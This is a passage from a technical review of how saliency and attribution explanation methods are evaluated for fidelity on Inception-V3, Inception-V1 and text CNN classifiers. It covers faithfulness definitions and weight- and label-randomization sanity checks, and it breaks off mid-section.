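# Inception-V3 and CNN Classifiers as Testbeds for Explanation Methods: Test Accuracy and Explanation Fidelity

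## The classifiers, the explanation methods and the meaning of fidelity

An explanation method takes a trained neural network, and usually one of its inputs, and returns an account of what drove the output. For an image classifier, the account is often a saliency map, which scores each pixel by importance. For a text classifier, the method scores words instead. Researchers compare these methods on testbeds, which are trained models together with their data. Two kinds of testbed recur in this literature: Inception-V3, an image network from 2015 whose designers worked mostly at Google, and small convolutional networks that classify sentences or reviews. Both have good test accuracy, which is the share of unseen examples on which a classifier's answer matches the label. Test accuracy does not measure an explanation's fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness and which is how well the explanation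 reflects what the model computes.

### Convolution, pooling and class scores

A convolutional neural network (CNN) receives an image as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. Its basic part is the filter, a small block of weights covering, say, 3×3 pixels. The network places the filter over one patch of the grid, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. This last step is called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Repeating the process at every position gives a new grid, the feature map, with high values where the patch matches the filter's pattern. Later layers apply their own filters to the feature maps of earlier ones. Between them, pooling layers shrink the grid by keeping only the maximum or the average of each neighbourhood.

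At the end a linear layer computes one number $z_k$ for each class $k$, the class score or logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

and the class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer. Most of the explanation methods below pick one class score, written $S(x)$ for an input $x$, and trace how it depends on the parts of $x$.

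### Inception-V3

Inception-V3 takes a photograph of 299×299 pixels and returns probabilities for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that was the main image recognition benchmark at the time. Some of the classes are very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) reported that, with a single view of each validation photograph, the most probable class was wrong in 21.2% of cases (the top-1 error) and the correct class was missing from the five most probable in 5.6%. The network has fewer than 25 million weights.

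Inception-V3 starts with a few ordinary convolution and pooling layers, followed by ten Inception blocks: three on a 35×35 grid, five on a 17×17 grid and two on an 8×8 grid. Each block applies filters of several sizes to the same input in parallel and stacks their feature maps into one output. Small filters detect fine detail, and larger ones detect patterns that cover more of the image. The network then averages each feature map over the last 8×8 grid, and the final linear layer computes the 1,000 class scores from the resulting 2,048 numbers.

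Inception-V3's block design comes from GoogLeNet, also known as Inception-V1, which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) entered in the 2014 ImageNet competition and described in *Going deeper with convolutions*. Each block runs 1×1, 3×3 and 5×5 filters in parallel with a pooling step. Before the larger filters, extra 1×1 filters combine the feature maps at each position into fewer maps, which reduces the computation the larger filters need. GoogLeNet has 22 layers with weights and takes images of 224×224 pixels.

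Inception-V3 has 42 layers and breaks large filters into smaller ones that need less computation. Two 3×3 filters in sequence replace a 5×5 filter, covering the same patch with 18 weights instead of 25, and on the 17×17 grid a 1×7 filter followed by a 7×1 filter replaces a 7×7 one. Training also uses label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class to about 0.9 instead of 1 and spreads the remainder evenly over all the classes. This keeps the top class score from growing far larger than the others. GoogLeNet also had small side classifiers attached to intermediate layers during training. Inception-V3 keeps one and adds batch normalization to it, which rescales the activations within each training batch. Inception-V3 has a top-1 error of 21.2% at 4.8 billion operations per image, compared with 29% at 1.5 billion for GoogLeNet.

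### The text CNN

Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, applied the design to text with a single convolutional layer. Each word becomes a vector of 300 numbers, which Kim took from an earlier model trained on 100 billion words of Google News. A sentence of $n$ words becomes a matrix with $n$ rows, which *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) treats as an "image". The filters span the full width of the matrix, because each row represents one indivisible word, and slide only along the sentence.

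A filter $w$ of height $h$ covers an n-gram, a run of $h$ neighbouring words. At position $i$ it produces

$$c_i = f(w \cdot x_{i:i+h-1} + b),$$

where $x_{i:i+h-1}$ holds the vectors of the words in the window, $b$ is a constant and $f$ is the ReLU. The network then keeps only the largest value over all positions, $\hat c = \max_i c_i$. Kim used 100 filters for each of the heights 3, 4 and 5, so any sentence, long or short, ends up as 300 numbers, each of which comes from one window of words. A final linear layer and a softmax turn them into class probabilities. On 10,662 one-sentence film reviews this network reached 81.5% accuracy at telling praise from criticism when training also adjusted the word vectors, and 76.1% when the vectors started at random.

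Later experimenters often changed the last part of the design. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) used 150 filters and inserted a hidden layer of 150 units between the filter outputs and the class scores, so the class score is no longer a plain weighted sum of the filter outputs.

### The explanation methods

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give compact formulas for the gradient-based methods. The simplest is the gradient map,

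$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

the derivative of the class score with respect to each input value. It measures how fast the score would change if one pixel changed slightly. Gradient times input, $x \odot \partial S/\partial x$, multiplies each derivative by the input value itself.

Multiplying the gradient by the input can change which feature ranks first. Take the score $S = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2$ at the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 10$. The gradient map is $(3,\ 0.5)$, which ranks $x_1$ first, while gradient times input is $(3,\ 5)$, which ranks $x_2$ first. Both rankings are correct, because a unit change in $x_1$ moves the score more, but $x_2$ contributes more to the current score. So even for a two-term sum, "importance" has no single meaning until we specify what it measures.

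Integrated Gradients (IG) addresses another weakness of the plain gradient, its behaviour where the score has levelled off. The method comes from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It needs a baseline input $\bar x$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or a zero word vector, and it averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

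$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar x) \odot \int_0^1 E_{\text{grad}}\big(\bar x + t\,(x - \bar x)\big)\,dt.$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input.

Suppose a score $S(x)$ rises with slope 1 up to $x = 1$ and is flat beyond that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, which suggests that the input is irrelevant. IG with baseline 0 averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2, which is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. It multiplies this average, 0.5, by the input change of 2 to get 1, which equals $S(2) - S(0)$. IG scores always add up to the output difference. The 2017 paper calls this rule completeness, but here it is called the summation property, because a later section uses "completeness score" for the share of a model's above-chance accuracy that its concept scores alone can recover.

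SmoothGrad reduces the visual noise in a map $E$ by averaging it over $N$ copies of the input with random noise $g_i$ added, $\frac1N\sum_i E(x+g_i)$. Guided Backpropagation backpropagates the gradient of the class score to the input but sets negative entries to zero at each ReLU. The result is usually sharper than a gradient map, but it is no longer the derivative of the class score. Grad-CAM takes the derivative of the class score with respect to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and uses it to weight those maps. This gives a coarse map of the regions that raise the score, with only 8×8 positions on Inception-V3. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this coarse map by the Guided Backpropagation map to recover pixel-level detail.

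LIME and SHAP don't need the classifier's gradients. LIME makes many altered copies of the input (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used 5,000 per text), records the classifier's output on each, and fits a linear model to the results, whose weights are the explanation. SHAP approximates the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a total among contributors. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is switched from a reference value to its actual value, taken over all possible orders of switching the features one by one.

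Concept vectors belong to another family of methods, which explain in terms of ideas instead of pixels or words. A concept vector is a direction in a network's internal activations that researchers take to represent something recognizable, such as stripes. A common way to look for one is to train a small linear classifier to detect stripes from the activations. If the classifier is highly accurate, the activations contain information about stripes, but as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the network may not use that information at all when it computes its answer.

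### Accuracy, fidelity and plausibility

Two hypothetical classifiers sort photographs into "cow" and "no cow". The test set has 1,000 photographs, and in 950 of them grass and cows are either both present or both absent. The first classifier computes its score from the animal and makes 50 mistakes, mostly on cows half hidden behind fences. The second computes its score from the grass alone and makes its 50 mistakes on photographs of cows on beaches and of empty meadows, so both classifiers have a test accuracy of 95%.

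If an explanation method is given a photograph of a cow in a field and returns a map that highlights the cow, the map is faithful to the first classifier but not to the second, which relies on the field. The two accuracy figures don't show this difference. People will probably find the map convincing in both cases, because they would point to the cow themselves.

Accuracy compares the model with the labels, fidelity compares the explanation with the model, and plausibility compares the explanation with what people expect. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, separate the first two for scientific models. In their terms, reliability concerns the match between a model's predictions and the world, while faithfulness concerns the model alone. They also warn that checking a saliency map against outside annotations,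 such as a box drawn around the animal, is evidence about fidelity only if the model tracks what is in the box. In the cow example, the classifier relies on grass, so this check would favor a map that wrongly highlights the cow.

A mismatch between an explanation and human expectation is equally hard to interpret. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni note that in text classification it can occur because the explanation method is poor, the model is inaccurate, or the model reasons differently from people. Only the first is a fault in the explanation.

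Two equally accurate models can behave differently. In the cow example, the classifiers make their mistakes on different photographs, so they disagree on 100 of the 1,000, and an experimenter could at least notice that they are different models. If the grass had misled one classifier on exactly the photographs where the fence misled the other, they would agree on the entire test set but still disagree on the next cow at the seaside. Madsen and colleagues cite similar work on real networks, in which models of indistinguishable accuracy gave contradictory attributions for the same input.

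### Two accounts of what makes an explanation faithful

Most later papers start from the account in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). It defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful. In their example, a judge reads a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but describes something the model did not do.

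They conclude from this that a test of fidelity should not rely on human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Nor should it rely on human-made reference answers, because an explanation should account for the model's mistakes as well as its successes. They also reject users' performance as evidence, using a thought experiment in which a system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations that look sensible and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights show what the classifier used.

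What the tests in use do measure rests, in their analysis, on assumptions that authors rarely state:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method whose explanations jump between near-identical inputs with near-identical outputs is then unfaithful.
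- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Without this, a heat map could not be faithful at all.

Jacovi and Goldberg report these assumptions without endorsing them. The first concerns models that make the same predictions, which is a far stronger condition than having the same accuracy. The two cow classifiers don't meet it, so a method can explain them differently without violating the assumption, and it should. The axioms behind IG include a related requirement called implementation invariance. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) states it, two networks that compute the same function on every possible input must receive identical attributions.

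Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for judging fidelity by degrees, for a given model and task or for a given region of inputs, rather than as a matter of yes or no. An explanation loses information because it simplifies, so someone can always find an input on which it is wrong. (They reserve the word "fidelity" for the rate at which an explanation that is itself a model, such as a decision tree, reproduces the original model's decisions. Here it has the broader sense.) *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts both their distinction and their degrees of fidelity, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test is a proxy with its own assumptions.

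"Reasoning process" is a loose phrase for a long chain of multiplications. Madsen and colleagues replace it with two conditions that an experimenter can check. Their definition is relative to a model, a set of interventions (such as removing a word) and a tolerance $\xi$. The first condition is agreement: the explanation's scores must predict what each intervention does to the output. With $\Delta$ for the observed change in the class score and $\hat\Delta$ for the change that the scores imply,

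$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi.$$

The second is validity: the interventions must produce inputs or internal states that the model was trained on or explicitly regularized for.

Suppose a map for the grass classifier attributes 5 points of the score to the cow. Painting the cow out should then lower the score by 5 points. If it lowers the score by only 0.2, the gap is 4.8 and agreement fails for any reasonable tolerance. But if the experimenter painted a grey rectangle over the cow, and the classifier had no grey rectangles in its training data, the 0.2 may reflect the effect of an unfamiliar image, and on this definition the trial is inconclusive. This is a problem for standard testbeds such as Inception-V3, which was trained on ordinary photographs, so blanking out pixels fails the validity condition however well a map predicts the result. Kim's text CNN is arguably better suited to one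 intervention, switching off filter outputs, because its training randomly set half of the 300 filter outputs to zero at each step.

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs wrote the definition while developing Steerling-8B, a language model they trained with masked words so that it would meet the validity condition. The definition suits their product, but critics of removal tests had raised the underlying concern for years before the product existed.

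Even when researchers agree on the interventions, they can disagree about which explanation is more faithful. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three accepted criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One is infidelity, which this report covers with the experiments that use it. The other two apply to a selected set of words. Sufficiency measures how much the class probability falls when the classifier gets only those words, so a small fall is good. Comprehensiveness measures how much the probability falls when the classifier gets all the other words, so a large fall is good.

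An invented example shows how they can differ. A review contains "superb", "wonderful" and "enjoyable". The classifier gives a praise score of 0.8 if at least one of the first two words is present and adds 0.2 for "enjoyable", so the full review scores 1.0.

| Words named as the explanation | Score with only these words | Fall (sufficiency, lower is better) | Score without these words | Fall (comprehensiveness, higher is better) |
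|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "enjoyable" | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

"Superb" scores higher on sufficiency and "enjoyable" scores higher on comprehensiveness. Both scores are exact, so measurement error doesn't explain the disagreement. Either of the first two words can make up for the loss of the other, so their contributions aren't independent, and "this word matters" can mean either that the word is enough for the verdict or that the verdict depends on it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is one shared requirement with three parts left open: the explanation's claim about the model, the altered inputs that claim covers, and the way the results are combined. In their view, these choices must depend on how the explanation will be used. Sufficiency is a reasonable choice for finding which words would have been enough for the verdict, and comprehensiveness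 for finding which deletion would change it.

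## Why explanation methods are tested on accurate classifiers

The definition of fidelity doesn't require an accurate model. Even a network with random weights computes a definite function of its input, and an explanation can describe that function correctly or incorrectly. Researchers still usually choose accurate classifiers as testbeds, for several reasons, some better than others.

### Something learned to explain

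People mostly want to know what relation between inputs and labels a classifier has learned, and test accuracy is evidence that it has learned one. Five classes picked at random from ImageNet's 1,000 would include the correct one 0.5% of the time. The top five predictions of the Inception-V3 model that Adebayo and colleagues used in 2018 included it 93.9% of the time, which chance can't explain.

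A network can reach high training accuracy without learning any general relation between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of two small image datasets and trained networks until they classified more than 95% of the training examples correctly. These networks did no better than chance on new images because they had memorized arbitrary labels. An explanation could still be faithful to such a network, but it could not reveal a general relation that the network had never learned.

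An accurate classifier may still have learned a shortcut, a feature that tends to accompany the label but isn't what the label refers to, like the grass in the cow photographs. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues cite evidence in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* that networks trained on ImageNet often rely on one such shortcut, texture.

Accuracy limits which shortcuts are possible. A classifier that looks only at grass can't be right more often than grass predicts the label. Suppose half the test photographs show cows, and grass and cows are both present or both absent in 70% of the photographs. A classifier with 95% accuracy must then be using something besides grass. If grass and cows matched in 95% of the photographs, it could be using grass alone. Experimenters who control the data can use this limit to prove that a model uses a feature they planted, as a later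 section describes. But for ordinary photographs, nobody has a list of all the shortcuts and how well each one predicts the label.

### Odd explanations of good models

If a saliency map for a cow photograph highlights the sky, a researcher will be more inclined to blame the explanation method when the classifier is very accurate. A classifier that is wrong half the time may be using the sky, and the map may be correct.

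In their benchmark of 11 saliency methods, Kowsar and colleagues include a model and dataset only if the model's test AUC is at least 0.80. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random member of a class above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. They also score explanations only on images that the model classifies correctly, to keep near-random predictions out of the comparison.

This reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it, because an accurate network can still behave oddly inside. Kowsar and colleagues cite work on deep ReLU networks whose gradients become less correlated with depth, until they resemble white noise. A noisy gradient map of such a network may correctly show that the gradient itself is noisy.

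Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found a related problem in single neurons of Inception-V1. In *Curve Detectors*, they varied the orientation and curvature of artificial curves, and barely perceptible changes moved a curve-detecting neuron's output by several standard deviations. An explanation of that neuron could change sharply between near-identical drawings and still be faithful, although under one of the assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, the change would be evidence against its faithfulness.

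If a test keeps only correct predictions, a method's scores don't show how well it explains the classifier's mistakes. Kowsar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters for their medical images because a clinician may most need an explanation when the classifier is wrong.

### Room to measure a fall

Many tests of explanation methods damage a model's weights or input and measure how much its performance drops, so the model has to start well above chance. Kim's text CNN, at 81.5% on film reviews, is 31.5 points above guessing, while a classifier at 55% is only 5 points above. On 1,000 test reviews, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 1.6 points. If deleting the words one explanation method picks out lowers the weaker classifier's accuracy by 2 points, and deleting those another method picks out lowers it by 4, the difference could easily be noise. Inception-V3's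 accuracy can fall much further, since its top-1 accuracy is 78.8% and guessing gives 0.1%.

The argument is sound, but accuracy is a coarse measure of damage. If hiding part of a photograph lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.60, the answer is still correct and accuracy doesn't change. Kowsar and colleagues therefore record both whether the answer is correct and the model's confidence as a share of its confidence on the original image, as they restore the highlighted regions of a blurred copy.

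A fall in accuracy is hard to interpret even when the starting accuracy is high, because interchangeable words and unfamiliar grey patches cause problems for accurate and inaccurate models alike.

### Public weights

Adebayo and colleagues downloaded their Inception-V3 from the public TensorFlow collection. Anyone can therefore run another method on the same weights and compare the results, knowing that retraining didn't cause the difference. Kowsar and colleagues do the same with newer networks and name the library release that supplied each set of weights.

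As a result, researchers use the same networks for years. *Feature Visualization* examines Inception-V1, which won the 2014 ImageNet classification task, and its appendix shows computer-generated images that excite the network's units from layer 3a to layer 5b. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* used Inception-V1 again in 2019, and researchers were still testing new tools on it in 2026.

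Copies of a network with the same name can differ. The public copy of Inception-V3 has a top-5 accuracy half a percentage point lower than Szegedy and colleagues reported. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) found a more serious discrepancy in a widely available PyTorch version of Inception-V1. One normalization layer differed slightly from the TensorFlow original, which significantly changed the model's behaviour, and Gorton had to correct this before comparing her results with the older studies.

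### Checking new tools against Inception-V1

The last reason depends much less on accuracy. Inception-V1 is less accurate than Inception-V3, but it is the better testbed for this purpose because researchers have catalogued parts of it neuron by neuron (a "neuron" here is one feature map). The catalogue sorts the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families, such as edge, colour-contrast and curve detectors. Its coverage is uneven, and researchers spent only a few minutes on some neurons.

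Cammarata and colleagues spent months studying the curve detectors, ten neurons in layer 3b that each respond most strongly to curves of a particular orientation. One of these, 3b:379, fires in 11% of cases across the dataset. Many of the photographs that activate it most show clocks, so it could have been a clock detector. To check, they traced its activation back through the previous layer and found that the curves in those images were responsible.

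Cammarata also labelled more than 800 image crops by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's expected output, which weights activations by size and frequency. The authors attribute the rest to labelling errors and misfires on noisy images. Their artificial curves are stronger evidence because the experimenter sets the orientation instead of judging it. Some of these simple drawings raised a neuron's activation 24 standard deviations above its dataset average.

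*Curve Circuits* (2021), by largely the same group, tested the account by using it to build a new network. The researchers worked out how the earlier layers combine lines and edges into curves, then set the new network's weights by hand to match. The handmade curve neurons responded approximately like the natural ones across a range of orientations and radii. This is a demanding test because a merely plausible account of curves would not have been enough to determine the weights.

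The ten neurons covered some orientations poorly. Cammarata and colleagues thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond to two different orientations, partly filled these gaps. Such neurons are hard to interpret. A common hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have neurons by representing each feature with a combination of neurons.

Gorton looked for these combinations with sparse autoencoders, a tool that had already produced interpretable features from language models. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a layer's activations $x$ from a long list of directions $d_i$, using only a few at a time:

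$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero for most features on any one input. Gorton trained autoencoders on five early layers, using 5 billion sampled activations and two to eight times as many features as neurons. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations between those the neurons cover.

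One double-curve neuron, 3b:359, split mainly into two single-curve features and one double-curve feature. When Gorton raised the penalty on active features, the two single-curve features grew and the double-curve feature weakened, which suggests that the double-curve feature was partly an artefact of the autoencoder. Gorton calls the work a very early report and gives examples but no systematic count.

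In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) moved on to layers 4a to 4e and asked whether the parallel filters of an Inception block specialize. His autoencoders kept exactly 32 features active at a time. The features of the 5×5 filters in layer 4a supported an earlier hypothesis that these filters handle complex geometric shapes, while those in the later layers mostly concerned animals. The agreement in layer 4a is weaker evidence than the curve results because Bozoukov again selected the examples and judged most of them by looking at images.

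In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested another new tool on the curve neurons, which they call a "known ground truth", before applying it to newer models. The tool replaces the autoencoder's single directions with blocks of directions, so that one feature can vary in several ways. A single block covered every orientation. As a drawn curve turned through a full circle, 59% of the variance in the block's output came from a component that repeats once per turn, 18% from one that repeats twice and 12% from one that repeats three times.

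Fel and colleagues conclude from this that the neurons of 2020 and the features of 2024 are both fragments of one continuous representation of orientation. They may well be right, but the catalogue is a weak standard for checking new tools because it is itself a set of explanations. Here they used the new tool's results to revise the entry that the tool was supposed to be checked against. They would presumably have blamed the tool if the block had covered only half the orientations.

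The drawn curves don't have this weakness, since their orientations are known regardless of what the network does. Another test by Fel and colleagues also avoids it by using artificial activations, made by adding up known shapes such as circles and spheres. Their blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each component, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. These results apply to a real network only if its activations have a similar structure.

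### From old CNNs to newer architectures

Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, has about 8 billion weights, more than 300 times as many as Inception-V3, and is still small compared with the leading systems. Small size alone doesn't make a CNN a bad testbed, because if ten neurons in a small network took months to analyze, it makes sense to develop tools on networks of that size. The more serious concern is that methods that work well on CNNs may not work on transformers, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models.

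Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, write that CNNs are still worth using because they are simple, efficient on small datasets and still widely used, and because modern CNNs compete with transformers, especially when data are limited. They add that many explanation methods for images were designed for CNNs, while transformers often need specialized ones. Their study compares 90 saved training stages of three CNNs, and a later section covers its results on accuracy.

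The wide use of CNN classifiers is a good reason to test explanation methods on them, because people need explanations of the classifiers they have. Using methods designed for CNNs makes the experiments easier to run, but it makes a good result less informative about anything other than CNNs.

Kowsar and colleagues tested transfer directly by running the same 11 methods on ResNet-50, a CNN from 2015; ViT-Base, a transformer that cuts an image into patches and combines information across all of them; and CLIP, which uses the same kind of transformer but learned by matching images to captions. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten medical image datasets, and averaged each method's rank over six measures. The table shows three of the methods. Occlusion hides one region at a time and records how far the model's confidence drops.

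| Method | ResNet-50: overall place (average rank on ImageNet) | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1st (4.50) | 11th (4.50) | 7th (2.83) |
| Grad-CAM | 4th (2.67) | 1st (2.17) | 2nd (6.17) |
| Occlusion | 3rd (4.00) | 5th (6.17) | 1st (5.33) |

The overall rankings suggest that results transfer badly between architectures, and Kowsar and colleagues warn against choosing a method without considering the architecture. The ImageNet results suggest better transfer. SmoothGrad has the same average rank on ResNet-50 and ViT-Base on ImageNet, so its sharp drop in the overall ranking comes from the medical images. Grad-CAM, designed for CNNs, is the best method on ImageNet for both networks, so a researcher who had tested only the CNN would also have chosen the best method for ViT-Base, but not for CLIP.

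These ranks need caution because they combine fidelity with other qualities, such as stability under small input changes, so a high rank doesn't necessarily mean a faithful explanation. The ranking for ViT-Base also contains an error, since its ranks go up to 12 for only 11 methods. Still, the difference between ViT-Base and CLIP is hard to attribute to architecture, because both models have the same one. Training changes which explanation methods do well, so replacing Inception-V3 with a single transformer as the standard testbed would leave much of the transfer problem unsolved.

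## Randomizing the weights of Inception-V3

Adebayo and colleagues ran the parameter randomization test on their copy of Inception-V3. The test compares two maps of the same image, one from the trained network and one from the network after its weights are replaced with random numbers, so it doesn't require a correct map to compare against. Randomizing the weights erases what the network learned in training. The network no longer recognizes anything, and a map that described the trained network's computation should change. In the linear model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, for example, the gradient map is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new map.

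### Seventeen phases and four measures

In the cascading version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues first randomized the output layer, which computes the 1,000 class scores, and recomputed the maps. They then moved down one block at a time without restoring the layers above, until the whole network was random after 17 phases. They drew the new weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results. In the layer-by-layer version, they randomized a single block and kept the trained weights everywhere else to find out which blocks each map depends on.

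They measured the similarity between the original and the new map in four ways:

- Spearman rank correlation compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 for the same order and about 0 for unrelated orders.
- The same correlation on absolute values ignores whether a pixel counts for or against the class.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images patch by patch, using the mean and variance of each patch and the covariance between them.
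- The HOG measure (histogram of oriented gradients) records the directions in which brightness changes in each small cell of a map and correlates these records, so it responds mainly to outlines.

Taking absolute values before computing the rank correlation can reverse the result. The maps $(4, -3, 2, -1)$ and $(-4, 3, -2, 1)$ have opposite signs at every pixel, and their rank correlation is −1 with the signs kept and 1 on absolute values.

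To calibrate the comparison, Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of 50 ImageNet photographs with random noise. The average similarities were all within 0.005 of zero, so a high value on Inception-V3 means the two maps really have something in common.

### Maps that survived

The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers randomized the weights. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM showed no change on any of the networks or datasets, whether the researchers randomized the network from the top down or one layer at a time. In another example, an Inception-V4 network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The Guided Backpropagation map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map with completely random weights.

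These maps stayed the same even though randomization had destroyed the learned function. Someone looking at a Guided Backpropagation map of a bird couldn't tell whether it came from the trained network or the randomized one. Even if such a map looks sensible, it can't help a developer find out what the network learned.

With IG and gradient times input, the outline of the bird, a junco, remained visible after many blocks were randomized, and the maps still resembled the originals by the HOG measure, SSIM and the correlation of absolute values. But the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the input, which leaves the bird's shape in the map whatever the gradient is, as the next section explains. The maps are usually displayed as absolute values, so a viewer sees the bird but can't tell that the signs have been scrambled.

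Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but on Inception-V3 its SSIM, one of their own measures, stayed as high as that of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are so coarse that two of them probably have a high SSIM even if their bright areas differ.

### Shuffled labels

The data randomization test trains a network after removing the relation between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues used two small datasets with ten classes each, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). They trained a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), in which every unit connects to all units of the layer below, and a CNN with two convolutional layers. With the true labels, the CNN reached 99.2% test accuracy on MNIST and the MLP reached 98.7%.

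The researchers then trained the same architectures on shuffled labels, which the networks memorized without learning anything that helped on new images. For each test image, the researchers compared the map from the network trained on true labels with the map from the one trained on shuffled labels.

Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke into more disconnected pieces. Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In the IG and gradient times input maps, many scores changed sign, but the digit remained easy to see. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake these for maps from a properly trained network. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same after someone assigned the diagnoses at random, it could not have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

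Digits are a poor choice for this comparison, though, because the background is black and even a network that memorized its labels has to get its information from the strokes. A faithful map of that network would also highlight the digit, and any change could appear only in the scores within the strokes.

### Why random filters produce edges

The surviving maps look like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks abrupt changes in brightness. An edge detector's output doesn't depend on training data or a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared edge-detector images with saliency maps from Inception-V3 and found them strikingly similar. Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the most similar maps and were also the least sensitive to randomization.

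A very small network shows how random weights can produce edges. It applies one random 3×3 filter $w$ to a grey image $x$, then a ReLU, and adds up the results:

$$l(x) = \sum_{i,j} \max\big(0,\ (w * x)_{ij}\big), \qquad (w*x)_{ij} = \sum_{k,m=-1}^{1} w_{km}\, x_{i+k,\,j+m}.$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's result is positive and 0 where the ReLU has set it to zero. A pixel away from the border lies under nine placements of the filter, and each contributes one weight to the derivative if its ReLU is active:

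$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k,m=-1}^{1} a_{i-k,\,j-m}\, w_{km}.$$

The gradient at a pixel therefore depends on the image only through the nine on-or-off values around it. In a uniform region these values are all the same, so the gradient is constant, but near an edge they differ and the gradient changes.

The effect is easy to calculate in one dimension. Take a row of pixels with brightness 1 on the left and 5 on the right, and a filter with weights $(2, 1, -2)$. In the dark part the filter gives $2 + 1 - 2 = 1$, and in the bright part it gives 5, so the ReLU is active in both. At the last dark pixel it gives $2 + 1 - 10 = -7$, and at the first bright pixel $2 + 5 - 10 = -3$, so the ReLU is off at both. The gradient along the row is then

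$$\ldots,\ 1,\ 1,\ -1,\ -2,\ 2,\ 3,\ 1,\ 1,\ \ldots$$

It is flat everywhere except at the four pixels around the edge. Different weights would give different values, but the values could still vary only near the edge.

Adebayo and colleagues suggest that a similar principle may apply to stacked layers. This can't be the whole explanation, because the calculation is for the plain gradient, which passed the test on Inception-V3. In a deep network, noise in the gradient hides the edges, whereas Guided Backpropagation keeps the image clean by dropping negative values.

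Viewers can also easily mistake edges for an explanation, because edges outline the object in the photograph, and people expect a good classifier to rely on that object. The maps may still contain some information about the network's architecture, since even an untrained convolutional network processes images in a structured way. Adebayo and colleagues accept such maps only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

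### Signs and black pixels

The short workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that trained and random networks gave explanations that were similar both visually and by rank correlation. Before the full paper appeared, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped to invent IG, defended it in a note about the workshop paper.

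They traced the high correlation on MNIST to two choices in the analysis. IG with a black baseline always gives a score of zero to black pixels, and nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. These pixels tie with one another in both maps, which pushes the rank correlation towards 1 whatever the network does. The analysis had also discarded the signs. Sundararajan and Taly recomputed the correlation on 50 images:

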